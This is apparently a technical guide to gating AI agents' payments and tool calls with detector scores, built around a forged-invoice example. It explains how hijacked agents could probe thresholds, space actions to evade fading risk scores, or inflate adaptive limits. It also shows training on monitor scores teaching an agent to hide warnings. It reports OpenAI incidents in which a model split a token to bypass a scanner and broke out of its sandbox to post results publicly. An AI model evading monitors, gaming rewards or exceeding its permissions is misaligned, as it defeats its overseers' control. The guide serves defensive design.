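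Since these events mostly report changes, a lack of events can mean that nothing has changed or that the connection has failed. A receiver can check the connection by requesting a verification event, which an interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires senders to support. The reply may not be immediate, and it shows only that messages are arriving, not that the detector can read the supplier file.

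The Authorization API by Gazitt and colleagues, often called AuthZEN after its working group, covers communication between an enforcement point and a decision point. A request contains a subject, an action and a resource, and can include the action's parameters and other context. For the forged invoice, the subject would be the agent, the action would be "pay" with the amount as a parameter, and the resource would be the forger's account. The decision point returns true or false, with optional context such as reasons.

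AuthZEN handles single actions much better than CAEP, but it has no defined field for a detector's score. A designer would have to put the score in the context and define its meaning for both the detector and the gate. AuthZEN also doesn't require the response to repeat the action's arguments, so a designer who signs the response should include a hash of them. Otherwise, someone might attach a signed "true" to a different payment.

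Two drafts would bring AuthZEN closer to what agents need. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) specifies how to turn a tool call and its parameters into an AuthZEN request before the tool runs. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a call that fetches a customer's record becomes a request with the customer's number as the resource and the agent's identifier in the context.

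The second draft, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), adds something close to a hold. After certain denials, an enforcement point can request approval and receive a handle for tracking the request. The denial stands until the decision point evaluates the action again, which it does after approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that both documents had become official working group drafts, so their details may still change.

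OpenTelemetry and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) are formats for recording events, and a company that already uses one can store a copy of each signal message in it. Neither format by itself ties a score to a waiting payment or makes the gate check an expiry time.

For the invoice agent, the company could use the Shared Signals names for the issuer, recipient, message identifier and time of issue. It would add its own fields for the hash, the score, the detector's health and the expiry time. It would also program the gate to reject any message missing a required field.

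### Who may read the scores

The gate needs the score, and the clerk who checks a held payment needs the reason codes and the evidence. It is harder to decide whether the agent should receive any of this. Telling the agent why the gate refused a payment can help an honest agent correct a wrong currency code or add a missing order number, but it can also help a hijacked agent find out what the gate will allow.

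Suppose the gate refuses first payments above a limit that the forger doesn't know, somewhere below $50,000. A hijacked agent could find the limit to the nearest dollar in at most 16 attempts by halving the remaining range each time, knowing only whether the gate allowed or refused each one. If each refusal also contained the score and the threshold, the agent could learn how close each attempt had come. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information from refusals.

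Hiding the score therefore only slows such probing, and the gate also has to keep a record of what it refused. Wang and colleagues' gateway stores refused actions by the capability requested and the target, so it can recognise a repeat attempt with different wording or another tool. A payment gate could treat any further payment to a refused account as a repeat, even if the amount and reference had changed.

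CAEP and AuthZEN both allow separate explanations for administrators and users. In one AuthZEN example, the administrator receives the number of the policy that the request failed, while the user sees only an instruction to contact the administrator. The invoice agent could receive "payment held, do not retry" while the clerk receives the reason codes. The gate's messages can reveal more about hard rules than about the detector's score. A forger who learns that the company pays only listed accounts still can't get paid without changing the list, but one who learns how the detector calculates its score may be able to lower it.

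Scores can also leak to the agent if the harness writes them to a log that the agent can read or includes them in the session record, and the agent may then e-mail them to the forger. A function that checks a payment without making it would let a hijacked agent test as many versions of the payment as it liked. AuthZEN includes optional searches that list the resources a subject may use, and on a payment gate such a search could return every account that the agent can pay. Gazitt and colleagues recommend that the decision point authenticate its callers, partly because an attacker could send many requests to work out its policies. The agent should have no credentials for the checking function, the searches or the detector.

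### Scores as a training reward

Training an agent to get low scores can teach it to hide the signs the detector looks for. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a numerical reward for its behaviour, and training makes behaviour with a high reward more common. An agent can reduce a penalty for high scores by making fewer suspicious payments or by hiding those signs, so training can make either behaviour more common.

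Suppose the developer gives the agent 1 point for each invoice it pays and subtracts the score from a judge that reads the agent's reasoning. An invoice arrives with an account that nobody has verified. The agent has three options:

| Behaviour | Points for paying | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clerk and do not pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, and write that nobody has checked the account | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
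| Pay, and leave that remark out | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, training favours the agent that pays and keeps quiet. Giving 0.5 points for asking a clerk would not be enough, because paying quietly would still score higher. Either asking must score more than 0.8, or the judge must also catch payments where the reasoning contains no warning. Meanwhile, the judge's average score falls, so the developer may believe that the agent has improved. GPT-6 Astra showed control over its own reasoning in OpenAI's tests, which could make such hiding easier.

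Such training can also work as intended. If the score depends on whether the account is in a supplier file that the agent can't edit, the agent can't lower the score with better wording. It has to choose a listed account or leave the invoice unpaid. The danger is greatest when the detector relies on text that the agent writes, such as its reasoning or its description of a payment.

A company can create the same pressure without a formal reward. Its developers might rewrite the agent's prompt until the alerts stop, or train the next version only on low-scoring sessions. An agent that keeps notes between sessions might record which payment descriptions got past the gate.

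The company should therefore exclude the live-payment detector's scores from the agent's training data and notes. It can train the agent on outcomes that the agent cannot write itself, such as frauds that clerks have confirmed with suppliers. Undetected frauds will still count as successes, so people also need to check a random sample of low-scoring payments.

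## Turning scores into decisions

The gate has checked the signal message and confirmed that the score of 0.87 belongs to the $50,000 payment, but it still has to allow, hold or block the payment. The thresholds for that decision should reflect how rare fraud is and how much harm each kind of mistake does, because the score doesn't include that information.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of which are harmful. A detector flags 90% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged calls is harmful. The share is this low because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

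The share of harmful actions among all actions is called the base rate. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

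Catching all 10 harmful calls instead of 9 would barely change these shares. Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

If a test contains a larger share of attacks than real use does, it can hide how often a detector's alarms will be false. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 1,650 skill files, which are instructions that people install for coding agents. The detector caught 76.9% of the 150 malicious files and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, and 87.5% of its alarms were correct. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same two rates would make only 0.7% of its alarms correct. A high share of malicious files may be realistic for skill files, since the paper cites a report that about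 20% of the skills in one public registry were malicious, but it would be far too high for most companies' payments.

A second check can remove many false alarms. SkillGate's first stage searches for 530 patterns, and on its own it caught 90% of the malicious files but flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding a language model to judge the flagged passages reduced false alarms to 1.13%, but detection also fell to 76.9%.

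The company can also score fewer actions, for example only the payments. The invoice agent makes 320 payments in 90 days, or about 1,300 a year. If one of those is forged and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detector raises about 13 false alarms a year. Scoring every e-mail the agent opens and every file it reads would produce many more, and most of those actions can't lose the company money by themselves.

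### Thresholds from costs

A threshold can be derived from costs if the score is calibrated, so that it equals the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. Assume also that a clerk who reviews a payment always reaches the right answer. Suppose a missed fraud costs $50,000, wrongly blocking an honest payment costs $200, and a review costs $10. The average cost of each response is then:

- **Allow:** $50,000 × p
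- **Review:** $10
- **Block:** $200 × (1 − p)

Allowing is cheaper than review when p is below 0.0002 (50,000p < 10), and blocking is cheaper than review when p is above 0.95 (200(1 − p) < 10). The gate should send everything in between to a clerk.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of blocking | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $5 | $10 | $199.98 | Allow |
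| 0.01 | $500 | $10 | $198 | Review |
| 0.97 | $48,500 | $10 | $6 | Block |

A payment with a 99% chance of being honest is still worth checking by telephone if $50,000 is at stake. If the harm were only $20, review would start at a 50% chance of dishonesty. If the harm were below about $10.50, review would never be the cheapest response.

One threshold for all payments is therefore a poor choice. The gate can read the amount from the tool call and hold any payment for which p times the amount exceeds $10. It would hold a $4,000 bill, for example, if p is above 0.0025. A forger could exploit this rule by splitting $50,000 into ten payments of $5,000, each with a threshold ten times as high. To prevent this, the gate should replace the single amount with the total of all recent payments to the same account, whether made or proposed.

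The upper threshold depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the clerk wrongly approves one in ten of the forged payments they review. A review then costs $10 plus $5,000 × p on average, and blocking becomes cheaper than review once p exceeds about 0.037, instead of 0.95. If nobody is available to review, the gate can only allow or block, and blocking is cheaper once p exceeds 0.004.

### When the score is not a probability

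These thresholds don't work with the invoice agent's baseline score, which measures how unusual a payment is. An ordinary $4,000 bill to a known account scored 0.09. If the gate treated that score as a 9% chance of fraud, it would calculate an expected loss of $360 and hold the payment. It would hold nearly all other bills too.

A score that is too low can cost more than the review it avoids. Suppose a detector scores a group of $50,000 payments at 0.0001, but one in 1,000 of them is fraudulent. The gate allows them all because the score is below its threshold. It saves $10 per payment by skipping review but loses an average of $50 per payment to fraud.

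A designer can correct a score by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used it for a monitor that checks an agent's plan before any of its tool calls run. This cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. That is accurate enough for a threshold of 0.75, but the gap is 65 times as large as the 0.0002 threshold for a $50,000 payment.

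Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a designer calibrates a detector on a test set in which half the calls are harmful, then uses it where one call in 10,000 is harmful. A score of 0.5, which meant even odds in the test, now means a chance of about one in 10,000, provided that harmful and harmless calls otherwise look the same as in the test. The designer can correct for this by multiplying the odds a score implied in the test by the base-rate odds in use, then dividing by the base-rate odds in the test. This correction doesn't help if attackers change their methods, because the harmful calls in the test set no longer show what a given score means.

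The invoice company has too little data to check its lower threshold. If the true fraud rate at some score is 0.0002, the company would need about 50,000 payments with that score to see ten frauds. At 1,300 payments a year, that would take 38 years. The company would do better to rank payments by score, set the threshold by how many its clerks can check carefully, and add a hard rule for large payments to new accounts.

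A language model's stated confidence needs the same caution. SkillGate's judge gives each file a label and a confidence from 0 to 1. The default policy blocks files labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7, quarantines those labelled suspicious at 0.5 or more, and only warns about the rest. Yang and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold using separate development data, so it is a setting that worked on that data, not a 70% chance that the file is malicious.

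Lowering that cut-off to about 0.14 raised detection from 76.9% to 82.4% and false alarms from 1.13% to 1.33%. This large change in the cut-off had little effect, probably because the judge gave few files a middling confidence score. If so, the score adds little information to the label.

The judge's answers also varied between runs. Three runs on the same 1,500 harmless files produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, possibly because the provider updated the model in between. At 100,000 harmless calls a day, those rates would produce between about 470 and 1,600 false alarms daily.

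### Which way a score may move a decision

Hard rules are useful where nobody can estimate a probability well, or where the company wants no exceptions. The invoice gate could apply its tests in this order:

1. It checks the hard rules, such as the list of payees, and refuses any payment that breaks one.
2. It adds the payment to the recent total for that account and compares the result with a fixed limit.
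3. It uses the score to decide whether to allow or hold the remaining payments.

In this arrangement the score is tighten-only, meaning it can make a decision stricter but never more lenient. A forger who tricks the detector into giving a very low score can still do only what the gate would allow without a detector. The drawback is that a low score can't let through an honest payment that breaks a rule, so a person has to change the rule or approve an exception.

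NEXUS instead keeps three kinds of evidence separate: nine fixed rules, an inspection of the arguments for things such as passwords and sensitive file paths, and a calibrated risk score. The rules and the inspection produce findings, each with a severity from low to critical. One policy then combines the findings with the score, so an operator can trace each decision to a named finding or to a threshold.

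| Most severe finding | Risk score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more critical | Any | Block |
| One critical | 0.75 or more | Block |
| One critical | Below 0.75 | Ask a person |
| High | Any | Ask a person |
| Medium | Any | Return the plan to the agent for revision |
| Low or none | 0.70 or more | Ask a person |
| Low or none | Below 0.70 | Allow |

Suppose the forged account's absence from the payee list is the only critical finding. A forger who keeps the score below 0.75 gets the payment sent to a clerk instead of blocked. The policy never allows such a payment outright, which is reasonable if the company treats the list as a guide. If the company treats the list as a strict rule, the policy should block the payment even when the score is low.

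The order of the tests creates another weakness. A plan with a score of 0.9 and no findings goes to a person, but the same plan with one medium finding goes back to the agent. A hijacked agent could add a small fault to its plan to avoid human review, at least for that attempt. The designer could prevent this by determining the response to each kind of evidence separately and applying the strictest one.

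Hossain and colleagues tested how often the policy chose the right response out of four. On 128 cases, it was right 64.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. Adding the score changed the response from asking a person to blocking in 35 cases, and blocking was right in all of them. The measured benefit therefore came from stricter decisions, which a score that is only allowed to tighten decisions could also produce.

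The researchers generated these cases from their own templates. The reported training, tuning and test sets add up to 491 cases, but the benchmark has 428, so some sets may overlap. On 200 harder cases, whose wording didn't match the rules' vocabulary, the policy chose correctly 43.5% of the time. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked, it blocked 30, referred 35 to a person and allowed 6. The language model GPT-4o chose correctly 55.5% of the time on the same 200 cases. Both were much better at recognising an unsafe plan than at choosing the right response to it.

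### ClawSentry's score and its three tiers

ClawSentry, the gateway for coding agents built by Wang and colleagues, applies the tighten-only principle more strictly. With the high-security settings used in the tests, the formula for its score becomes:

S = (0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5) × (1 + 0.70 × D6/3)

D1 to D3 rate the tool, target and command. D4 rates the session, D5 the agent, and D6 signs of injection. A score of 0.50 marks medium risk, 1.20 high risk and 1.80 critical risk.

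ClawSentry has no ratings for payments, so suppose a designer rates both the payment tool and the new account 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The payment isn't a shell command, so D3 is 0. The agent reads outside e-mail, so D5 is 1. If the session has been quiet and the forged invoice contains no hidden instruction, the score is (0.80 + 0 + 0.15) × 1 = 0.95. The table shows how other evidence would change the score.

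| Evidence | Sum in the first bracket | Multiplier | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible forged invoice in a quiet session | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Medium |
| The same, with signs of an injected instruction (D6 = 2) | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.39 | High |
| The same, after several risky actions (D4 = 2) | 1.45 | 1.47 | 2.13 | Critical |

Signs of injection multiply the other risks instead of adding to them, so they matter little when the agent is reading a harmless file and much more when it is about to pay somebody.

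ClawSentry's review has three tiers:

- **Fixed rules** handle clear cases without a language model. A dangerous tool aimed at stored credentials counts as critical whatever the formula gives, while simply reading an ordinary project file normally counts as low risk.
- **A short semantic review** compares the action with 25 known attack patterns and asks a language model once about its intent.
- **A longer investigation** lets a language model examine files and the session's history over several turns, using read-only tools.

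Wang and colleagues counted 1,150 model reviews, of which only 114 were longer investigations. Settling most cases with fixed rules saves money and keeps most hostile text away from the reviewing models.

The reviewing model can raise the risk level freely but needs a separate clearance to lower it. For the forged invoice, it could raise the level after finding a hidden instruction in the e-mail, but it could not lower the level based only on a general remark that the supplier is trustworthy. Operators can also specify what a session is for, but this can only make decisions stricter.

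Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 tasks in which a coding agent receives a poisoned skill file. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task, without ClawSentry and with it.

| Agent and model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% → 12.50% | 38.7% → 25.66% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% → 15.03% | 42.6% → 30.07% |
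| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% → 12.40% | 37.4% → 23.14% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2% → 9.09% | 20.6% → 15.58% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% → 10.20% | 31.0% → 16.33% |

With ClawSentry, attack success fell from 33.5–49.7% to 9.09–15.03%, while task success fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points. On a separate set of 58 tasks with harmless skill files, four of the agents had a combined completion rate of 98.7% with ClawSentry and 100% without it. ClawSentry interfered little with ordinary work, at least on tasks the agents found easy.

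The poisoned skill files themselves made the agents worse at their tasks. On 60 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% with a clean skill file, 31.7% with a poisoned one, and 25.0% when ClawSentry was added to the poisoned one. The poison accounts for 18.3 of the 25 points lost and ClawSentry for 6.7, which is only four tasks. The tests also treated every held action as blocked because nobody was there to approve it, so a company with attentive reviewers might lose fewer completed tasks.

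The ClawSentry team ran these tests itself, and eight of the benchmark's ten authors also co-wrote the ClawSentry paper. For the figures without ClawSentry, the team used the benchmark's published results instead of rerunning the tests. The team also excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, which removed 34 of the 155 tasks for Claude Code with GLM-5.1.

A smaller test gives better evidence of the effect because the team ran every version itself on the same 60 tasks. Attacks succeeded 58.33% of the time without protection, 57.14% with a published set of fixed rules applied before each tool call, and 8.62% with ClawSentry. The large reduction is therefore unlikely to come only from comparing results produced at different times. Like the comparison of reviewing models, though, this test used attacks written without knowledge of ClawSentry.

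### Risk that builds up and fades

Some attacks consist of actions that each look acceptable. NEXUS at first judged each turn of a session separately, and it missed the critical turn in all 95 test sessions with such attacks. Hossain and colleagues then added a memory of what sensitive material the agent had seen, what permissions it had used, how often it had tried something unsafe, and how much it had spent. With this memory, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on 25 harmless sessions. Because the team wrote all 120 sessions itself, the result shows that memory can fix this fault but is weak evidence of how well NEXUS would work on real agents.

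If a session's risk score never fell, every long-running agent would eventually be blocked. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer in which suspicious events add to a session's risk score and expire after a set time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents.

Li acknowledges that this protection depends on how long risk lasts and how an attacker spaces out their actions. A simple example shows why. Suppose the risk total halves every 10 minutes, and a hijacked agent does something worth 0.3 every 20 minutes. The total falls to a quarter between these actions, so it develops as follows:

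| Time | Left from before | New signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| 20 minutes | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 40 minutes | 0.094 | 0.3 | 0.394 |
| 60 minutes | 0.098 | 0.3 | 0.398 |

The total levels off at 0.3 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4, so the agent can continue indefinitely without reaching a threshold of 0.5. With a signal every 10 minutes, the total would pass 0.5 at the third signal. To stay below the threshold, the attacker only has to wait a little over 13 minutes between actions.

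A sharp cut-off has the same weakness. In ClawSentry's tests, its rating of recent risk excluded risky events more than 300 seconds old, but its record of refused actions can still catch a slower repeat attempt. On a 60-task sample, attack success rose from 12.73% to 19.30% with this record switched off.

A longer half-life would catch slower attacks but would also let harmless oddities accumulate. For payments, an exact total over a long period works better than a fading score. Suppose the gate allows at most $10,000 in 30 days to any account that the company first paid within that period. If an agent tried to send such an account ten payments of $5,000, 20 minutes apart, the gate would block the third. The gate should keep this total by account rather than by session. A session total would reset when the session ended, as PRISM's session risk does, and a forger could then send another invoice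 the next day.

Li's tests provide little evidence about fading risk itself. On 80 hand-written cases, PRISM blocked 24 of 44 attacks without its policy proxy, which applies fixed rules to tool requests, and 42 with it. The increase of 18 equals the number of tool-misuse cases in the test set that such rules decide. PRISM also wrongly stopped 5 of the 36 harmless cases. Li plans a test without the session risk, but the preliminary results don't include one.

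### Limits that rise when the agent insists

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) measures accumulated risk by counting what an agent does. Before a task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most 3 emails", and selects a list of permitted tools for that kind of task. Ordinary code then blocks any call that breaks these rules. But an instruction such as "pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify a payee or an amount, so it would give the invoice agent few useful limits.

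RATION also limits the total number of tool calls, the number that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks, so about 5% of harmless runs exceed any one limit. Blocking all of these runs would be too disruptive, so when a run exceeds a limit, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

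RATION multiplies the limit by 1.5 after each intervention to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly. If past invoice runs set the limit at 12 calls that change something, it rises to 18 after one intervention and about 91 after five. An agent that a forger has hijacked can therefore get a much higher limit by triggering repeated interventions. Asking the agent to reconsider is also a weak check, since the hijacked model gives the answer. Du and colleagues mention that a system with a user present could ask the user instead. For payments, only a person should be able to raise the limit.

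The team tested RATION on four benchmarks in which outside text is written to redirect an agent. Attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest one and to 1.4% or less on the other three. On all four, agents under attack completed more of their users' tasks with RATION than without it.

Most of the reduction in attack success came from the hard limits. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the limits taken from the user's request cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%. The rising limits then brought it down to 1.4%, but task success under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom part of the hardest benchmark, adding the rising limits left attack success unchanged at 6.4%.

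The researchers also attacked their own system with inputs they adjusted repeatedly to get past it. In the telecom tests, the best of these attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the trusted descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%. This test provides stronger evidence than one with fixed attacks, although the same team designed both the attacks and the defence.

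### Matching the response to the evidence

A mild response is appropriate for weak evidence only if it has some effect. Wang and colleagues compared three responses to a suspicious skill file on the same 60 tasks. When ClawSentry refused the file, 8.47% of attacks succeeded. When it admitted the file but added a warning to its text, 24.56% succeeded. When the agent instead received a safety note during the task, as if the user had written it, 10.53% succeeded. Task success was only slightly lower with refusal (18.64%) than with the warning (21.05%).

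A warning in the text leaves the decision to the agent, which has already read the attacker's words. PRISM's first response is also a warning to the model, so it probably adds less protection than the later responses. For the invoice agent, a message such as "be careful with new accounts" could accompany a hold but shouldn't replace it.

Holding a payment until a person reviews it is stronger, but people can review only a limited number. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company with 100,000 calls a day has about 1,009 alarms to check each day. At five minutes each, that is 84 hours of work, or a full day's work for more than ten people. At a rate of 0.01%, the 19 alarms would take about an hour and a half.

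The cost calculation appears to justify even the larger number. If each harmful call would cost $50,000, letting a flagged call through would lose an average of $446, while a review costs only $10. But clerks may stop looking closely, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If clerks caught no more than that, each alarm sent to review would cost an average of $395, including losses from the frauds they approved. Blocking every flagged call would be cheaper, at $198 per alarm.

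A company should therefore set its thresholds so that clerks receive no more payments than they can check properly. Clerks can work through the queue from highest to lowest expected loss, which is the probability of fraud times the amount, or by amount alone if the score isn't calibrated. A forger then can't hide a $50,000 bill behind many suspicious $40 ones. If the queue still grows too long, the remaining payments should wait, even though this also delays honest suppliers.

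The invoice company has a much smaller problem. It makes about ten first payments to new accounts every 90 days, which means roughly 40 reviews a year. At $10 each, the reviews cost about $400 a year, so they pay for themselves if they stop one $50,000 forgery in 120 years.

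## Handling late, missing and stale scores

The gate can apply the thresholds to the $50,000 payment only if it has a current score when it decides. But a detector can take several seconds, crash, or send a score based on outdated information. How long the gate should wait, and what it should do if no score arrives, depends mainly on whether the company could undo the action.

### Three timings

With synchronous scoring, the gate holds each action until the detector has scored it. The forged payment can't reach the bank before its score reaches the gate, but the agent has to wait for the detector.

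The gate can also decide immediately, using the session's latest score, which the detector updates in the background. This score covers only the actions that the detector has finished processing. If the agent opened the forged e-mail two seconds ago, the score may not reflect that yet.

With asynchronous scoring, an action runs before its score arrives, so the score can't stop it. The gate can still respond by pausing the session or holding later actions. ClawSentry blocks actions before they run and reviews their results afterwards, and the review has this limit. Wang and colleagues point out that a bad result can lead to closer scrutiny of a later action only if the review finishes before that action starts.

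Suppose the detector needs four seconds for each score, the invoice agent acts once a second, and nothing waits:

| Second | The agent's action | Scores the gate has received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the forged e-mail | None |
| 1 | Looks up the supplier | None |
| 2 | Saves a copy of the invoice | None |
| 3 | Pays the $50,000 | None |
| 4 | Files the e-mail | The e-mail |

By the time the e-mail's score arrives, the agent has completed about four more actions, including the payment. The number of extra actions is roughly the detector's delay multiplied by the agent's speed, so an agent that took five actions a second would complete about 20.

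This assumes the detector can score several actions at once. If it handles one at a time, it finishes 15 in the first minute while the agent produces 60. The other 45 wait in a queue, and the last one gets its score about three minutes late. The company needs at least four copies of the detector running in parallel to keep up with this agent.

The gate can avoid this problem by making only the payment wait. When the payment's score arrives at second 7, the gate already has the scores for the three earlier actions. It can require all four scores before releasing the money, which adds only four seconds to the session. Making every action wait would also avoid the problem, but a session of 20 actions would then take 100 seconds instead of 20.

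A fast first check can shorten the average wait further. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the extra computation used by classifiers that check its models' output from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. With the same method, if a light check takes 0.05 seconds and sends 5% of actions to the four-second detector, the average wait is 0.25 seconds. The slow detector can score the other 95% afterwards, so an action the light check missed may still raise an alarm.

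### What OpenAI's session monitor can stop

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole session. OpenAI built it after problems with an internal model that works on its own for long periods. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the complete token. The model wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

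OpenAI paused access to the model in response to such incidents. It then added further training, new tests and a monitor that checks the session as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false.

OpenAI doesn't say how fast the monitor is or whether actions wait for it. A pause can stop the rest of a session, but a company that copied the design couldn't assume the pause would stop the action that caused the alarm.

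In another of OpenAI's incidents, the user had told the model to post some results only to Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. Pausing the session a few seconds after the post would not have made the method private again.

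OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. However, it published no rates, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way during a replay. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill in its environment, but it timed out and did no damage. If the command had succeeded and the detector had been one of those processes, OpenAI would have lost the detector's scores.

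OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The result is encouraging, but it covers a short period and a small group of internal users.

### Choosing a timing for each tool

The company can choose a timing for each of the invoice agent's tools based on what it could still fix if a bad score arrived late.

| Tool | Can the company undo the action? | Timing |
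|---|---|---|
| Read an e-mail or look up a supplier | There is no outside change to undo | Score afterwards |
| Save or convert a file in the workspace | Yes, from a backup | Score afterwards |
| Draft a reply or prepare a payment | Yes, until somebody sends it | Latest session score |
| Delete an e-mail | Yes, while the mail system keeps deleted messages | Latest session score |
| Run a shell command | It depends on the command | Latest session score if the shell is confined to the workspace and has no route out, otherwise wait |
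| Send an e-mail | No | Wait |
| Pay an invoice | Usually not | Wait |

The agent can open an e-mail without waiting for its score. But the e-mail can mislead the agent, so the gate should have the score before it allows a payment.

The company can sometimes make an action easier to undo. If its bank lets it schedule payments for the next day and cancel them before they go out, the gate could delay every first payment to a new account until the next day. A slow detector or a clerk would then have several hours to find the forgery. The agent must not be able to make the payment go out earlier, and somebody has to act on the alarm before the bank executes the payment.

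Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend heavier monitoring for riskier uses. They report that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Many file edits are easy to undo, so not all of these tools have to wait for a score, but a builder can no longer assume that most tools only read data. They mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026. Nobody caught it for two hours, and restoring the access controls can't undo the exposure.

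### Between the check and the payment

Even a synchronous score describes only the situation at the moment of the check. Suppose the detector scores a $4,000 payment to a known account at 10:42:07, and the gate is due to send it at 10:43:50. In between, the supplier calls to report that a thief has taken over the account, and a clerk removes it from the payee list. The tool call hasn't changed, so its hash still matches. If the gate relied on the earlier check, it would send the money to the thief.

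Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The gate can narrow it by repeating its quick checks just before it contacts the bank. These need only a few lookups, and they include checks of the payee list, the account's recent total, and whether anybody has paused the session.

Two payments can also exceed a limit together if the gate checks both before it records either. Suppose the limit for a new account is $10,000 in 30 days, and the agent proposes two payments of $6,000 at the same moment. The gate compares each payment with an earlier total of zero and allows both, so $12,000 goes out. To prevent this, the gate should check the new total against the limit and record the payment in one step that no other payment can interrupt. If it later refuses the payment, it can subtract the amount from the total.

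Components that run after the check can still let an unchecked action through. Envoy, a proxy that relays requests between programs, can ask an outside service whether to allow a request. Envoy's *External Authorization* warns that a later step may make the proxy work out the request's destination again. If the first destination needed no check and the new one does, the request reaches the new destination unchecked. The invoice company would have the same problem if another program could rewrite a payment after the gate approved it.

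Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, uses a safer order. Its admission webhooks are outside services that can examine a requested change before the system accepts it. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, all the webhooks that modify requests finish before those that only validate them start, so the validating webhooks check the final version. A payment gate should likewise be the last component that handles the call before it reaches the bank.

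### How long a score stays valid

The expiry time in the signal message limits how old a score can be when the gate uses it. It should be longer than the gate normally needs to act on a score, but short enough that the relevant facts are unlikely to change before the score expires. Two minutes is plenty for a payment that the gate sends within a few seconds. A clerk may take an hour to check a held payment, so the gate should request a new score when the clerk releases it, in case the detector has new evidence about the supplier or the session.

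A fixed expiry time works badly for session scores, because an agent that acts once a second can take 120 actions before a two-minute score expires. The detector can instead send each score with the number of the last action it covers. If the score covers the session up to action 41 and the agent proposes action 52, the score leaves out the ten actions in between. The gate might allow a gap of ten and then make the agent wait for a newer score. If the detector takes four seconds, the normal gap for this agent is about four actions, so a limit of three would interrupt it constantly.

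Clock errors can also make an expiry time wrong. If the detector's clock is three minutes slow, a score meant to last two minutes will have expired before it arrives. If the clock is three minutes fast, the gate will accept the score for five minutes. For a synchronous score, the gate can avoid this by starting its own timer when it sends the request.

### Scores in the wrong order

A detector that scores several actions at once may finish them out of order. Suppose each session score covers everything up to and including a numbered action, and the score for action 43, which is 0.9, arrives before the score for action 41, which is 0.2. A gate that keeps whichever score arrived last would replace a high-risk score with an older low-risk one. The gate should compare the action numbers and keep the score for action 43.

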